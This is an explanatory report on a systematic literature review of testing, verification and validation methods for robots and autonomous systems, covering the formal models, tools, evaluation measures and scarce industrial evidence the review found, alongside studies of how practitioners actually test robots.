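# The systematic review of robot and autonomous-system testing by Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz

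## What the review asked and how it selected 195 papers

*Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2022), by Hugo Araujo, Mohammad Reza Mousavi and Mahsa Varshosaz, is a systematic literature review of research on how to check that robots, drones, self-driving cars and similar machines behave as they should. In a systematic review, the authors find, select and classify papers by explicit rules so that others can check the result. Araujo and Mousavi were at King's College London, and Varshosaz was at the IT University of Copenhagen. The review appeared in June 2022 and then in a 2023 issue of *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* (volume 32, issue 2, article 51). The authors found many mathematical models and methods for proving things about them, but few agreed measures of how well any method works and very little evidence from industry.

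Robotic and autonomous systems (RAS) are machines and software that choose their own actions with little human control. For the review, a system also had to deal with a physical environment and keep working for long periods without human intervention. This excluded parts that are not autonomous systems themselves, such as a single camera module, and programs that only process stored data.

### Testing, verification and validation

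To test a robotic arm that helps a person with limited mobility put on a jacket, engineers run the arm, or a simulation of it, on chosen cases (a sleeve snags, the person lifts the wrong arm) and compare what it does with what it should do. Verification establishes whether the arm meets its stated requirements, such as never pulling harder than a fixed limit. Engineers can attempt this by proof, by exhaustively searching a model of the arm's behaviour, or by testing. Validation establishes whether the arm does what its users need in their real setting. An arm could meet every stated requirement and still fail validation because it takes twenty minutes to put on one sleeve.

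Araujo and colleagues make the same distinction between verification and validation, but they use "testing" to cover testing, verification and validation. A "testing" paper in their tables may therefore contain a mathematical proof and no test runs.

Autonomy makes each of the three harder. *Before autonomy takes control*, a 2026 survey of robotics testing, attributes the difficulty to close interaction with hardware, uncertain surroundings, disturbances and the autonomy itself. A robot can meet so many situations that test designers struggle to foresee the ones in which it will fail. Verification is harder because a requirement about the dressing arm also involves the cloth and the person, so somebody has to model them all. Koopman and Wagner's earlier overview of autonomous vehicles, which Araujo and colleagues summarise, adds other obstacles: no driver is ready to take over, some algorithms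 can behave differently from run to run, and some learn their behaviour from examples.

Validation now also concerns whether the machine's choices meet the user's needs. In *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (2022), Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues argue that people trust a conventional machine if it works reliably, but if a machine makes decisions, they also want to know that it decides for their benefit. The paper gives the example of the robot in the film *The Terminator*, which nobody would want to be more reliable.

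### The Verifiability Node

That article describes the research programme that paid for part of the review. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, ran a £33 million programme on trustworthy autonomous systems, divided into "Nodes", each a large project on one theme. Mousavi led the Verifiability Node with Ana Cavalcanti and Jim Woodcock. Its budget was £3 million, according to the University of York's *Trustworthy Autonomous System* page, and its grant, EP/V026801, partly supported Araujo and Mousavi during the review. The review probably began before the Node started in November 2020, because the first literature search stopped at papers from 2018.

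Mousavi and colleagues hold that no single verification technique is enough for autonomous systems, partly because these systems reach decisions in different ways. A programmer may fix the decisions in code, they may emerge from feedback from the environment, or the system may weigh its own goals against changing circumstances. Different techniques suit each case. A single machine also has many layers, from physical components and low-level control up to planning and contact with users. On the dressing arm, a proof about the software that decides when to stop would not show whether the force sensor detects a caught thumb.

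They therefore want a collection of techniques whose results support one another: formal proof, tests derived from models, simulation, monitoring of the system while it runs, and statistical methods. They consider a universal modelling language or tool neither feasible nor desirable, and the Node set out to build a framework that would connect the existing ones. In the article, the people running the programme describe its aims, but they report no experiment in which a mixture of techniques beats a single one. Anyone who accepts their argument has a practical reason to want a broad survey, because combining techniques requires knowing which exist, what kind of model each one needs and how far anyone has tried them out.

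### The four questions

Following medical usage, Araujo and colleagues call whatever a paper contributes to testing an "intervention". It may be a new technique, but a changed process or a tool also counts. They put four questions to the literature:

1. What types of model do researchers use? A "model" here is any source of information, or any simplified description, that steers the testing or helps to judge its outcome. The authors recorded models of the system and its surroundings separately from models of the properties that the system should have.
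2. Which measures do researchers use to evaluate interventions? Efficiency is the time and resources that an intervention needs. Effectiveness concerns the type and number of faults that it finds. Coverage is any measure that helps testers decide when they have tested enough.
3. Which interventions have tools, and can other people obtain them? The authors separated tools that researchers built for the intervention from existing tools on which it depends.
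4. Which interventions have evidence that they apply to large-scale and industrial systems? The evidence consists of case studies, which the authors sorted into small-scale examples, benchmarks and industrial cases.

The review is intended for practising engineers as well as researchers. The last two questions probably matter most to engineers, since a method with no tool and no realistic trial is hard to adopt.

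### From SERP-test to a scheme for robots

To answer such questions across many papers, reviewers need to record the same attributes for each paper, a step known as coding. Araujo and colleagues took their attributes from SERP-test, a scheme for classifying research on software testing in general. Mousavi and Varshosaz already knew the scheme because they and one of its inventors, Emelie Engström, had helped write a 2019 review that used it. That review covered regression testing, which means re-running tests after a change to the software.

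Engström and Petersen (2015), in *Mapping software testing practice with software testing research*, designed SERP-test to narrow the gap between researchers and industry. They observed that researchers tend to classify a technique by how it works, while practitioners start from a problem. SERP-test describes techniques and problems in the same terms, using four facets: the intervention, its effect or objective, its scope (the part of the testing process it affects) and the constraints of its context. They tried it with a tester who had more than twenty years' experience and wanted to know how much regression testing to do. The tester could start from the scope "test planning", narrow the options to interventions that improve effectiveness, then drop those that cannot handle a complex system.

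Araujo and colleagues revised the categories over several rounds as they coded papers, and the result differs a good deal from the original.

| Facet | Engström and Petersen | Araujo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A facet without subcategories | No separate facet |
| Context | Properties of the system under test; available information; people's abilities | Type of system; technique; models; tools and languages |
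| Effect | Adapting testing to a new context; solving a new problem; diagnosing testing; improving it | Metrics; process; technique; tooling |
| Scope | Test planning, design, execution and analysis | Testing a model (simulation, formal verification) or the actual system (with or without running its code) |
| Evaluation | No such facet | Small, benchmark or industrial case study |

The new evaluation facet directly addresses the fourth question. The revised context facet has no category for people's abilities, so the coding does not show which methods a team could use without training in formal logic, although Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz name the learning curve as something future studies should examine.

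### The search

The review began with a pilot study of 26 seed papers, which were known in advance to be relevant. The authors chose them in consultation with four experts, three from universities and one from industry, each with roughly two to three decades of experience. They used the seed papers to find search keywords, refine the selection rules and try out SERP-test.

The authors then searched Google Scholar and the digital libraries of the ACM and the IEEE. To match their query, a paper had to contain at least one term for a kind of system, such as "robots" or "UAV" (unmanned aerial vehicle), and at least one for a kind of checking, such as "testing" or "model checking". The first search covered 2008 to 2018 and returned 3,030 papers.

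To check whether the query had missed any papers, they then followed up references in the papers already included, compared the results with the papers covered by three earlier reviews, and approached 50 academics and 15 industry experts. They mention all 65 people in the abstract, but report in the method section that eight sent detailed comments, seven academics and one person from industry. That is respectable outside scrutiny for a literature search, but very little of it came from practitioners.

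The check led to three revisions of the query. The authors added words such as "swarm", "automated driving" and "assurance", and widened "autonomous vehicles" to "autonomous". They dropped "machine learning", "deep learning", "neural networks" and several other terms because these had produced no papers worth coding. The search could still find papers that test a neural network inside a car through the word "autonomous", but the review is a poor guide to research on testing learned components by themselves. The authors also moved the starting year to 2014, because they had found only a handful of relevant earlier papers, and later extended the search through 2019, so the review includes nothing from 2020 or later. They never ran the improved query on the years before 2014, so the review may understate the early work.

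The revised searches added 7,679 papers, for a total of 10,709. The total in the abstract is 10,735, probably because it includes the 26 seed papers, though the authors do not say so. In the conclusion of their May 2022 manuscript, they report 10,534 results and 192 included papers, and nothing in the text explains either figure. The discrepancies are too small to affect any finding.

### From 10,709 results to 195 papers

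A paper qualified if it dealt with testing robotic and autonomous systems in the broad sense, considered software together with the physical machine, and offered some evidence of applicability. The authors excluded patents, short papers, and work that was not in English, not available online or not peer-reviewed. They also excluded studies of remotely piloted machines and most studies of a single component in isolation, because they wanted methods that address the qualities of a whole system.

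Two of these rules affect how to read the results. The authors excluded papers with no evidence of applicability before coding, so the scarcity of industrial evidence they report is among the better-supported papers. The other rule concerns simulation. Because so many papers merely used a simulator, the authors considered excluding them unless they made a clear contribution to testing, had an available tool or showed industrial use. The authors also count tools and industrial use to answer their third and fourth questions, so this rule may make simulation research look better equipped than it is.

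The authors first screened 10,709 papers by title alone and removed 88% of them, leaving 1,247. They then read the abstracts of those papers and applied the exclusion rules, which left 195, about 1.8% of the search results. Search words as common as "autonomous" and "simulation" made a steep cut inevitable. But it is hard to tell from a title whether a study treats a whole system or one part of it, and the authors do not report how many people judged each title or how often they agreed.

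Araujo and colleagues promise in the manuscript's outline to discuss threats to the study, meaning reasons why its results might mislead, but they never do. Ampatzoglou, Bibi and colleagues, who examined literature reviews across software engineering, consider dealing with such threats crucial to a review's credibility. Araujo and colleagues did put the seed papers, search results and coding in a public repository, so readers can check individual decisions.

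Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz read all 195 papers in detail and coded them with the adapted scheme. The resulting counts cover only published research. Carmakers and robot manufacturers do a great deal of testing that never reaches a peer-reviewed paper, so a method that is routine inside companies could be almost absent from the counts. The counts also cannot rank the methods. The authors recorded which measures each paper used but did not pool the results, and two papers that both report verification time usually concern different systems. When they call temporal logics (formal languages for requirements about what must always, never or eventually happen) the "most widely used" way to state requirements, they mean that more of these papers use temporal logics than any other way.

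## The models and tools that the papers use

Araujo and colleagues found a formal statement of requirements in fewer than a third of the 195 papers. About 40 papers state their requirements in some kind of temporal logic, far more than use any other notation. Close to half of the papers use a model of behaviour.

A requirement for a delivery robot might be "never enter the lift while somebody is getting out". A model of its behaviour might be a diagram of its modes (waiting, riding, delivering) and the events that switch it between them. Formal verification needs both, since it checks the modelled behaviour against the requirement.

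Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz also sorted the models in three other ways. A model is formal if it has a precise notation, a precise meaning and a method for reasoning with it, and informal otherwise. It is quantitative if it can represent measurable quantities such as delay, speed or probability, and qualitative otherwise. A domain-specific model has a vocabulary for one kind of machine, while a domain-agnostic model can describe different kinds, such as drones and lifts. Every requirement language they found is formal and domain-agnostic.

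### Requirements in temporal and epistemic logic

Temporal operators such as "always" and "eventually" let an engineer state that a gripper always stays closed while the arm carries a glass. Fifteen papers use linear temporal logic, which describes one course of events from start to finish. Two use computation tree logic, which describes branching futures and can express, for example, that the robot always has some way back to its charger.

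Epistemic logic adds operators for what an agent knows. If two drones share a landing pad, a requirement might be that a drone descends only when it knows that the other has left. Temporal operators alone do not capture the difference between the pad being empty and the drone knowing that it is empty. Seven papers use logics that combine time and knowledge, several of them to verify swarms without fixing the number of robots in advance. Araujo and colleagues call epistemic logics common in their abstract, but Alessio Lomuscio co-wrote all seven papers, so the count reflects one productive line of research more than wide adoption.

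### Behaviour as states, steps and reasons

A transition system consists of a set of states and the possible steps between them. A robot vacuum cleaner could have the states "docked", "cleaning" and "stuck", with steps from "docked" to "cleaning" and from "cleaning" to either of the others. If no step leads out of "stuck", a search of the model will show that the robot can fail to return to its dock. State machines are similar, but attach events or conditions to the steps. About two dozen papers use state machines, automata or transition systems. Another eight use Petri nets, a notation suited to systems in which several things happen at once. In one of these papers, Lill and Saglietti modelled forklifts that decide which goes first through a narrow passage.

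Belief-desire-intention models describe an agent's behaviour by the reasons behind it. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis defines beliefs as the agent's possibly incorrect information about itself and its surroundings, desires as its long-term goals, and intentions as the goals it is actively pursuing. A rescue robot might believe that its battery is low, want to find survivors, and intend for now to reach the charger.

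Dennis gives a small example of how to verify such an agent. The agent has two plans: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow the path if it believes there is a path. The requirement is that an agent that believes there is an obstacle tries to stop. Two possible beliefs give only four combinations to explore. If the programmer has given the path plan the higher priority, the search finds that the agent drives on when it believes there is both an obstacle and a path, which violates the requirement. Dennis reports that errors of this kind, where several things happen at once, are typical of what the method finds. The search is manageable because other software almost always turns raw sensor readings into yes-or-no facts before the agent uses them.

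Seven of the 195 papers use belief-desire-intention models. Dennis co-wrote four of them, and Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder wrote two.

### Probability and continuous motion

Sensors, radio links and people are unpredictable, so some researchers attach probabilities to the steps between a model's states. Araujo and colleagues report that the share of studies with such models rose from 4% before 2019 to 14%, which they still consider low. Robots also move continuously, which plain states and steps represent poorly. Differential equations describe how a car's position and speed change over time, and hybrid automata combine such equations with discrete modes. Bresolin and colleagues used hybrid automata to analyse a surgical robot, whose arm follows different equations when it moves freely and when it touches tissue.

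The table counts the papers that Araujo and colleagues list under the main types. A paper can appear in more than one row.

| Model | What it describes | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | Requirements on a sequence of events | 15 |
| Epistemic temporal logics | Requirements on what agents know | 7 |
| Probabilistic computation tree logic | Requirements with a minimum or maximum probability | 5 |
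| Timed computation tree logic | Requirements with deadlines | 3 |
| Differential equations | Continuous motion | 8 |
| Belief-desire-intention models | Decisions and the reasons for them | 7 |
| Communicating sequential processes | Components that exchange messages | 7 |
| Finite state machines | States and steps | 6 |
| Timed automata | States, steps and clocks | 6 |
| Markov chains | States and steps with probabilities | 6 |
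| Hybrid automata | Discrete modes with continuous motion in each | 3 |

The counts are so small that one research group can greatly change a row's total. For example, Ana Cavalcanti, one of the leaders of the Verifiability Node, co-wrote five of the seven papers on communicating sequential processes.

Araujo and colleagues are inconsistent about whether qualitative or quantitative models dominate. They note a "prevalence of qualitative models", but also report that only about a third of the papers with a behaviour model use a qualitative one. Their tables suggest that the answer differs between requirements and behaviour. Over two thirds of the papers with formal requirements use qualitative logics, while most behaviour models are quantitative. Researchers may thus model a car's braking in detail but check only that it eventually stops, even though a pedestrian's safety depends on how soon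 it stops. Araujo and colleagues call for requirement languages that cover time, probability and continuous motion together, and these counts seem to support that call.

### A worked example: a robot at a doorway

This example is invented and does not come from the review. A delivery robot has to get through a narrow doorway. On each attempt, it passes with probability 0.90, stops short and tries again with probability 0.08, or hits the frame with probability 0.02, which ends the run. The requirement is that it eventually passes with probability at least 0.99.

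Let *p* be the probability that the robot eventually passes. It can pass at once, with probability 0.90. It can also stop short, with probability 0.08, and then it faces the same doorway with the same chance *p* as before. So:

*p* = 0.90 + 0.08*p*

0.92*p* = 0.90

*p* = 0.90 / 0.92 ≈ 0.978

The robot's probability of passing is below 0.99, so it fails the requirement. It would also fail the requirement "the robot eventually passes" in plain linear temporal logic, but so would a robot that hit the frame once in a million attempts. The probability threshold lets an engineer specify how much risk is acceptable.

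The doorway model is a discrete-time Markov chain, which Prism's manual recommends for purely probabilistic behaviour in discrete steps. Prism is a model checker, a program that searches a model's states to check whether a formal requirement holds. For a requirement like this one, it in effect sets up an equation for each state and solves them all together. The doorway needs only one equation. If the robot has ten battery levels and twenty possible positions, and a person can stand in any of twenty places, the model has 10 × 20 × 20 = 4,000 states. A computer can easily solve a model of that size, which would be impractical by hand, but each new feature multiplies the number of states again. In one of the 195 papers, Bao and colleagues built a tool for drone flight plans that could handle complex models on which Prism and similar tools had timed out.

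A model checker cannot verify that the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 are correct. If the robot actually hits the frame with probability 0.005 and passes with probability 0.915, then *p* is about 0.995 and the robot meets the requirement. In 200 trial attempts, an engineer should expect about four collisions if the collision probability is 0.02 and one if it is 0.005, a difference that chance could easily hide. The model also uses the same probabilities for each retry as for the first attempt, which is doubtful if the robot stopped because a trolley was in the doorway.

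Zhao and colleagues worked on this weakness in a study that the review describes. They estimated the probabilities in a Markov chain from data, verified the model, and then monitored the running robot to check that the estimates still held.

### Prism, Uppaal, Gazebo and Simulink

Four tools stand out in the review for the number of papers that use them. They answer different kinds of question.

| Tool | Papers | What the engineer supplies | A question it can answer |
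|---|---|---|---|
| Gazebo | 13 | A three-dimensional scene with a robot in it | What happens when this robot drives at this doorway? |
| Uppaal | 11 | State machines with clocks | Does the robot always stop within half a second of detecting a person? |
| Matlab/Simulink | 11 | Equations and diagrams of a control system | Does the steering settle, or does it swing from side to side? |
| Prism | 10 | States and steps with probabilities | How likely is the robot to get through? |

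Uppaal, like Prism, is a model checker, but it specialises in timing. According to Uppaal's *Introduction*, it suits systems that consist of communicating processes with a finite control structure and real-valued clocks. A clock can force a step ("leave this state within two seconds") or block one until enough time has passed. Dennis describes its use for cars joining a platoon, a convoy in which each car automatically follows the one ahead. The tool that checked the cars' decision-making software could show that a car never starts to join without the leader's agreement, but it could not express how long joining takes, which matters on a motorway. The researchers therefore built simpler timed models of the cars and their messages, and used Uppaal to check whether a car could complete the manoeuvre within the desired time, given assumed times for each part.

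Gazebo is a simulator that computes how a robot's body moves through a virtual scene and what its sensors would detect. Researchers often combine it with the Robot Operating System (ROS), which, despite its name, is software that passes messages between a robot's components. Thirteen papers use ROS, and eight of these also use Gazebo. In their abstract, Araujo and colleagues list the model checkers Prism and Uppaal first among the most widely used tools, but more papers use Gazebo than either of them. Model checkers are still the most used type of tool, because many papers use less common ones.

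Matlab is a program for numerical computing, and Simulink is its graphical extension for modelling systems that change over time. Control engineers draw a controller and the machine it controls as connected blocks, then simulate the two together. Araujo and colleagues suggest that such models could be a middle ground between formal models and the informal ones used in most robot simulations. This is attractive because many engineers already have Simulink models of their products, whereas they would usually have to build a Prism model from scratch.

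### Searching a simple model or sampling a detailed one

Formal verification is by far the most common strategy in the 195 papers, followed by simulation. In its usual form, model checking covers every behaviour that a simplified model allows. A simulator runs a much more detailed model, but testers see only the runs they try.

The doorway example shows what each approach can miss. Even if a simulator reproduced the three probabilities exactly, a tester who ran the robot 100 times, each time until it passed or crashed, would have about a one in nine chance of seeing no crash. The model checker cannot miss the crash, because it examines every step in the model. But the simulator can represent wheels that slip on a wet floor or a glass door that the laser scanner fails to detect, and the three-number model cannot. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2018) argue in *Formal Specification and Verification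 of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that such systems are correct. That is true, but neither can a proof about a model that leaves out the glass door.

Dennis illustrates the danger with an experiment on a car's cruise control, which received four signals: safe to accelerate, at the speed limit, driver braking and driver accelerating. With no assumptions about how the signals combine, the model checker explored 4,906 states and took just over 32 minutes to verify a requirement about when the car brakes. The researchers then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. This reduced the search to 1,677 states and about eight minutes. Next they removed a feature that had let the software overrule a driver who accelerated at an unsafe moment. The altered program violated the requirement when the driver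 was unrestricted but still satisfied it under the assumptions. The researchers found the fault when they ran the program on a simulated motorway with an unrestricted driver. A runtime monitor, a program that watches a system while it operates, detected that the driver had broken an assumption.

Some researchers use statistical model checking, which estimates a probability from sampled runs of a formal model. It can handle larger models than exhaustive search can, but its answer is somewhat uncertain. Araujo and colleagues call Prism a statistical model checker at one point, but in their list of tools they call it a probabilistic one, as its developers do.

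Researchers can also use a formal model to choose which situations to simulate. Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder tested a robot that works alongside people. Because random human actions would rarely have produced an interesting encounter, they generated sequences of human and robot actions from belief-desire-intention models and with Uppaal, then ran the robot's actual code on them in the Gazebo simulator.

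### Which tools other people can obtain

The tools in the table existed before the studies that used them. The 195 papers also introduced 37 new tools, mostly for simulation and model checking. Araujo and colleagues found that other people could obtain 30 of these at the time, and they class 27 as open source. The remaining seven were private, including a simulator for the flight software of NASA's Mars rovers.

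Those figures are compatible with the review's more negative conclusion that very few papers come with a public tool. Researchers who build a tool usually release it, but most papers introduce no tool.

Araujo and colleagues found no licence for 13 of the 30 available tools. Copyright applies by default in such cases, so a company could read the published code but would have no clear right to build it into its own process. Licensing can also limit companies' use of established tools. At the time of Uppaal's 2019 releases, its developers offered it free of charge only for non-commercial work in academia.

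Tools are scarcest outside simulation and formal verification. Araujo and colleagues found a considerable lack of tools for runtime monitoring and for model-based testing, in which engineers derive test cases from a model. They call model-based testing the least researched strategy, although their table lists about fifteen papers on it and only eight on runtime monitoring. They also found no open-source tool for the particular needs of mobile robots other than road vehicles and aircraft.

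## Missing measures, benchmarks and industrial evidence

An engineer who has found a suitable tool still needs to know how well the method behind it works, but Araujo and colleagues found that only about a third of the 195 papers measure this at all. The reviewers sort the measures into efficiency (time and resources), effectiveness (faults found) and coverage (whether the tests exercise the robot and its surroundings thoroughly enough).

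Suppose a testing method runs overnight on a hospital robot's software and finds two faults. The software could contain only those two faults, or two hundred. Without a measure of test adequacy, nobody can tell whether another night of testing is worthwhile.

### What the papers measure

Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz list 61 papers that measure the performance of a method. Of these, 39 measure efficiency, 17 measure coverage and 13 measure effectiveness, with a few papers in more than one group. So only one in fifteen of the 195 papers reports how effective its method is, and some of those use a weaker measure than faults found, such as the number of test cases. The imbalance is understandable because time is easy to measure, while measuring the share of faults a method finds requires a robot whose faults researchers already know, perhaps because they planted them.

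Most of the measures are generic, which means that they would apply equally well to a drone, a lift or a payroll program.

| Measure | Kind | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Time to verify a model or carry out the testing | Efficiency | 16 |
| Size of the state space | Efficiency | 14 |
| Time to execute tests or simulations | Efficiency | 9 |
| Coverage of code, states or transitions | Coverage | 8 |
| Number of failures | Effectiveness | 1 |

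Araujo and colleagues state in their abstract that the most used measures are the number of failures, the size of the state space and verification time. Their table supports the last two, but it lists only one paper under the number of failures and three more under closely related counts such as faulty scenarios.

Generic measures make methods hard to compare. Verification time depends on the computer and on how much detail the modeller left out. A model with 4,000 states may describe a simple robot in detail or a complicated one roughly.

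The papers are more specific when they measure the robot itself. Thirteen check for collisions or obstacle avoidance, and seven measure how far a machine strays from its intended path. These figures matter to users, but they are weak evidence of test quality, because a car may hit nothing either because it is safe or because the tests were easy.

### An illustration: 60 situations at a doorway

This example was invented for this report. A delivery robot has to work in three lighting levels, four crowd densities and five door widths, which makes 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 situations. Its developers run 1,000 simulations without a failure. The runs include all four crowd densities, but only the brightest light and the three widest doors, so they cover 1 × 4 × 3 = 12 of the 60 situations, or 20%.

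The robot has not failed in any run, which looks excellent. Another 1,000 runs without a failure in the same 12 situations would make the record look even better, but coverage would stay at 20%. If the robot's camera cannot detect people in dim light, testers will never discover this from these runs.

Full coverage can still miss failures. The developers could reach 100% with only 60 runs, one in each situation. If the robot fails in 2% of runs at a narrow door in dim light, a single run there has a 98% chance of missing the problem. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, they need 149 runs in that situation, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049. Doing this for all 60 situations takes 8,940 runs. Tools for automated scenario tests at scale, such as the one in *RoboVAST* (2026), make such numbers more practical, but somebody still has to choose the situations, and these 60 don't include a wet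 floor.

### Measures designed for particular machines

Araujo and colleagues see a recent trend towards domain-specific measures, which fit one kind of machine and the ways it can fail. One is situation coverage, the measure in the doorway example. Another concerns interactions between features. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested a self-driving system that combined cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. Features that work on their own can still conflict, for instance if one accelerates while another brakes, so it makes sense to measure how many combinations the tests have tried.

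Other researchers measure the cost of testing in euros per kilometre, or they measure neuron coverage, which is the share of units in a neural network that the tests activate. Neuron coverage is more specific to neural networks than to driving. For example, tests could activate many units without including a child running into the road.

The authors cite only seven papers for this trend, almost all on autonomous vehicles, so the trend is modest. They believe researchers could adapt most of these measures to other machines. They also point out that robotics researchers do not seem to have adopted the average percentage of faults detected, an established measure of how early an ordered set of tests reveals faults.

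### Few shared benchmarks and few industrial trials

Even with a good measure, results are comparable only if different methods are applied to the same problem, which rarely happens in robot testing. Araujo and colleagues report that about 54% of the methods were evaluated only on a small case study, usually an example built for that one paper, and about 10% were evaluated in an industrial context.

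Most of the remaining papers fall under "benchmark", which Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz define broadly as any case that other researchers could reuse, whether or not anyone has. Their list has 47 entries, including a robot vacuum cleaner, a surgical research kit and a drone that inspects wind farms, and no entry has more than two papers. Gruber and Althoff came closer to the usual meaning by using a scenario from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving problems, to evaluate a tool for predicting traffic.

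Industrial evidence is scarce by any of the three figures the authors give, though the figures do not quite agree. In their results they count 20 methods, but the list repeats one paper and so contains 19. They later give the share as 10%, which fits that count. In their conclusion they write "less than a handful". They may have had a stricter standard in mind there, but they do not explain it.

Ten of the 19 papers concern road vehicles. By strategy, the review lists eight industrial studies under simulation and only three under formal verification, so the most published methods are not the ones with the most industrial trials. One of the formal verification studies, by Selvaraj and colleagues, applied three formal techniques to the control software of an autonomous vehicle and compared how each dealt with industrial problems, which makes it unusually useful to a company choosing between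 techniques.

### Recommendations to researchers and practitioners

Araujo and colleagues ask researchers above all to agree on rigorous measures of efficiency and effectiveness, and to build real-world benchmarks for applying them. They also want more public tools and more work on testing and runtime monitoring of complex, detailed robots. Marine robots and groups of cooperating robots need particular attention. For cooperating robots, they found hardly any work on how the communication network affects safety, even though late messages can make it hard for a convoy of cars to brake together.

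Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz also recommend that researchers develop methods jointly with companies. They attribute researchers' use of generic and rather simple models to a lack of input from industry. This is plausible, but a review of papers cannot test it, because researchers may also choose simple models to make a proof possible.

The review contains less advice for practitioners. Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz suggest that companies start by building formal and quantitative models of their products, since many of the published methods need one, and that makers of other machines adapt methods from road vehicles. They consider methods for swarms and cooperating robots too immature for practical use. Search-based testing and interaction testing stand out for their use in industry. Search-based testing uses an algorithm to find the scenarios that bring a system closest to failure, such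 as those with the smallest gap between a car and a pedestrian. Interaction testing tries combinations of features or conditions.

The suggestion to start with formal models fits poorly with the review's own evidence, because only three industrial studies used formal verification. A company with a limited budget might reasonably begin with search-based tests in a simulator it already owns.

### What robot developers report

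A review of peer-reviewed papers can show that researchers publish few industrial trials, but finding out how companies test their robots requires asking them. *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems*, published by Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues in 2020, reported interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with 12 practitioners from 11 companies and institutions. The researchers excluded two people whose work turned out not to concern robotics, and identified 12 testing practices and 9 challenges from the remaining ten interviews.

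Afzal and colleagues conclude that practitioners have not generally adopted model checking and formal specification, which supports the review's findings on formal methods. Their interviews also suggest why effectiveness is hard to measure. Developers often lack an oracle, a way to decide automatically whether the robot behaved correctly. For example, testers cannot count failures consistently until someone decides whether stopping five centimetres from the target is a failure.

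One participant did measure test adequacy, using the share of the customer's requirements that the tests covered. This is a domain-specific measure in everyday use, but it depends on the requirements being complete. Another participant's robot produced sensor data at −30 °C that nobody had anticipated. Tests can cover every requirement on a list that omits low temperatures and still miss this problem.

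The interviews also describe much testing that a search for new methods would miss, because companies have little reason to write papers about ordinary engineering habits. In field testing, developers run the whole robot in surroundings like those where it will work. One participant did this once or twice a week, and two others held field tests of one or two weeks after each development cycle. Five participants kept detailed logs, which developers can replay to find out why a robot acted as it did.

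### Ten months with a disinfection robot

In 2022, Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger's *Testing Service Robots in the Field* examined field tests of a mobile robot, made by the start-up Kelo, that disinfects rooms with six ultraviolet lamps. Because the light can harm people, the robot switches the lamps off when its cameras detect someone nearby. The researchers interviewed three developers and examined records from a ten-month test campaign, including 46 test reports, 16 incident reports and a list of 1,656 log files.

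The developers used two kinds of field test. Two or three times a week, they took the robot into real surroundings without a formal plan and tried to make it fail. Once a feature was stable enough, they ran planned endurance tests full-time for a week. They then added difficult cases from the informal sessions to the planned tests.

They also made the tests harder in steps. They first tested whether a stationary robot could detect a person, then partly hid the person behind a desk or a wall, then let the robot move, and finally tested detection during a complete disinfection job. This helped them trace failures to their causes. For example, if the robot detects people while stationary but misses them while moving, the developers know to look for a problem related to movement.

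Kelo had some of the domain-specific measures that Araujo and colleagues find lacking in research, such as the time to disinfect an area and the distance the robot should have travelled by each milestone. These measures describe the robot, not the quality of the tests. The developers had also built a tool to link test runs to requirements and faults, but they used it only occasionally because recording and annotating each run took too long for a small team, and this lack of time can keep industrial evidence out of the literature.

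### Simulation, formal tools and guidelines in practice

Developers disagree about simulation. Five of the ten people Afzal and colleagues interviewed considered it too unrealistic for testing their robots, and one said it "just doesn't reflect the real world". But in an anonymous online survey reported in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025), simulation-based testing was the most common way to check autonomous components, narrowly ahead of unit and integration testing and of manual reviews.

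The difference is probably because 40% of the survey's respondents worked in the space industry, where engineers cannot regularly test a probe at its destination. Teams that can easily test their robots in the field, such as those working on cleaning robots, have less need of a simulator.

The survey appeared in 2025, but its respondents answered between April and June 2019. Its data therefore suit a comparison with the review, whose newest papers are also from 2019, but are a poor guide to current practice. The 110 qualifying respondents had worked on autonomous systems, model-based software engineering, or both, but far fewer reached the questions on verification. Of the 32 who answered the relevant question, 56% had specifically verified or validated the autonomous functions. Automated analysis of models was the least used method for autonomous components, at 3%, compared with 20% for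 simulation.

This agrees with the review's finding that formal methods have little industrial use, although about a quarter of 33 respondents did use tools to check their models. The tools they named included Prism and Uppaal, so some engineers were using researchers' favourite model checkers on real projects without necessarily publishing the results.

Several developers wanted better guidance. A manager at a cleaning-robot company told Afzal and colleagues that a standard process for testing robots would be welcome. Song, Engström and Runeson combined a literature review with a focus group and four interviews in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (2021), and they also counted the lack of standards and guidelines among the main challenges.

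In *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024) present 20 guidelines for robots built on the Robot Operating System, 8 for developers and 12 for quality assurance teams. Their first version had only 8 guidelines, all drawn from research papers. Three experts asked for more precision and concrete examples, so the researchers also searched open-source robotics code, where they found working solutions that a search of papers alone would have missed. They split a single guideline on stating requirements, for example, into separate ones for formal logic, domain-specific languages and descriptions of scenarios.

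To validate the guidelines, Caldas and colleagues used two questionnaires to gather 55 answers about how applicable, clear and useful the guidelines were. Favourable answers suggest that developers would try the guidelines, but they do not show that following them helps teams find more faults, so this attempt to help practitioners also lacks a measure of effectiveness.

### What small and self-selected samples cannot show

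None of these studies can establish how common a practice is among robot companies. Afzal and colleagues say they looked for variety and make no claim about popularity. Ortega and colleagues followed one robot at one start-up with 20 software developers, and a maker of surgical robots may work differently.

The larger samples have a similar problem. The survey's 56% is 18 of 32 respondents. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues recruited through contacts, conferences, mailing lists and emails to more than 300 people who had published papers on autonomy, so their respondents may be closer to research than most engineers are. Caldas and colleagues recruited partly through a forum for users of the Robot Operating System. People who care about testing are probably more likely to answer such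 requests, which would make practice look better than it is.

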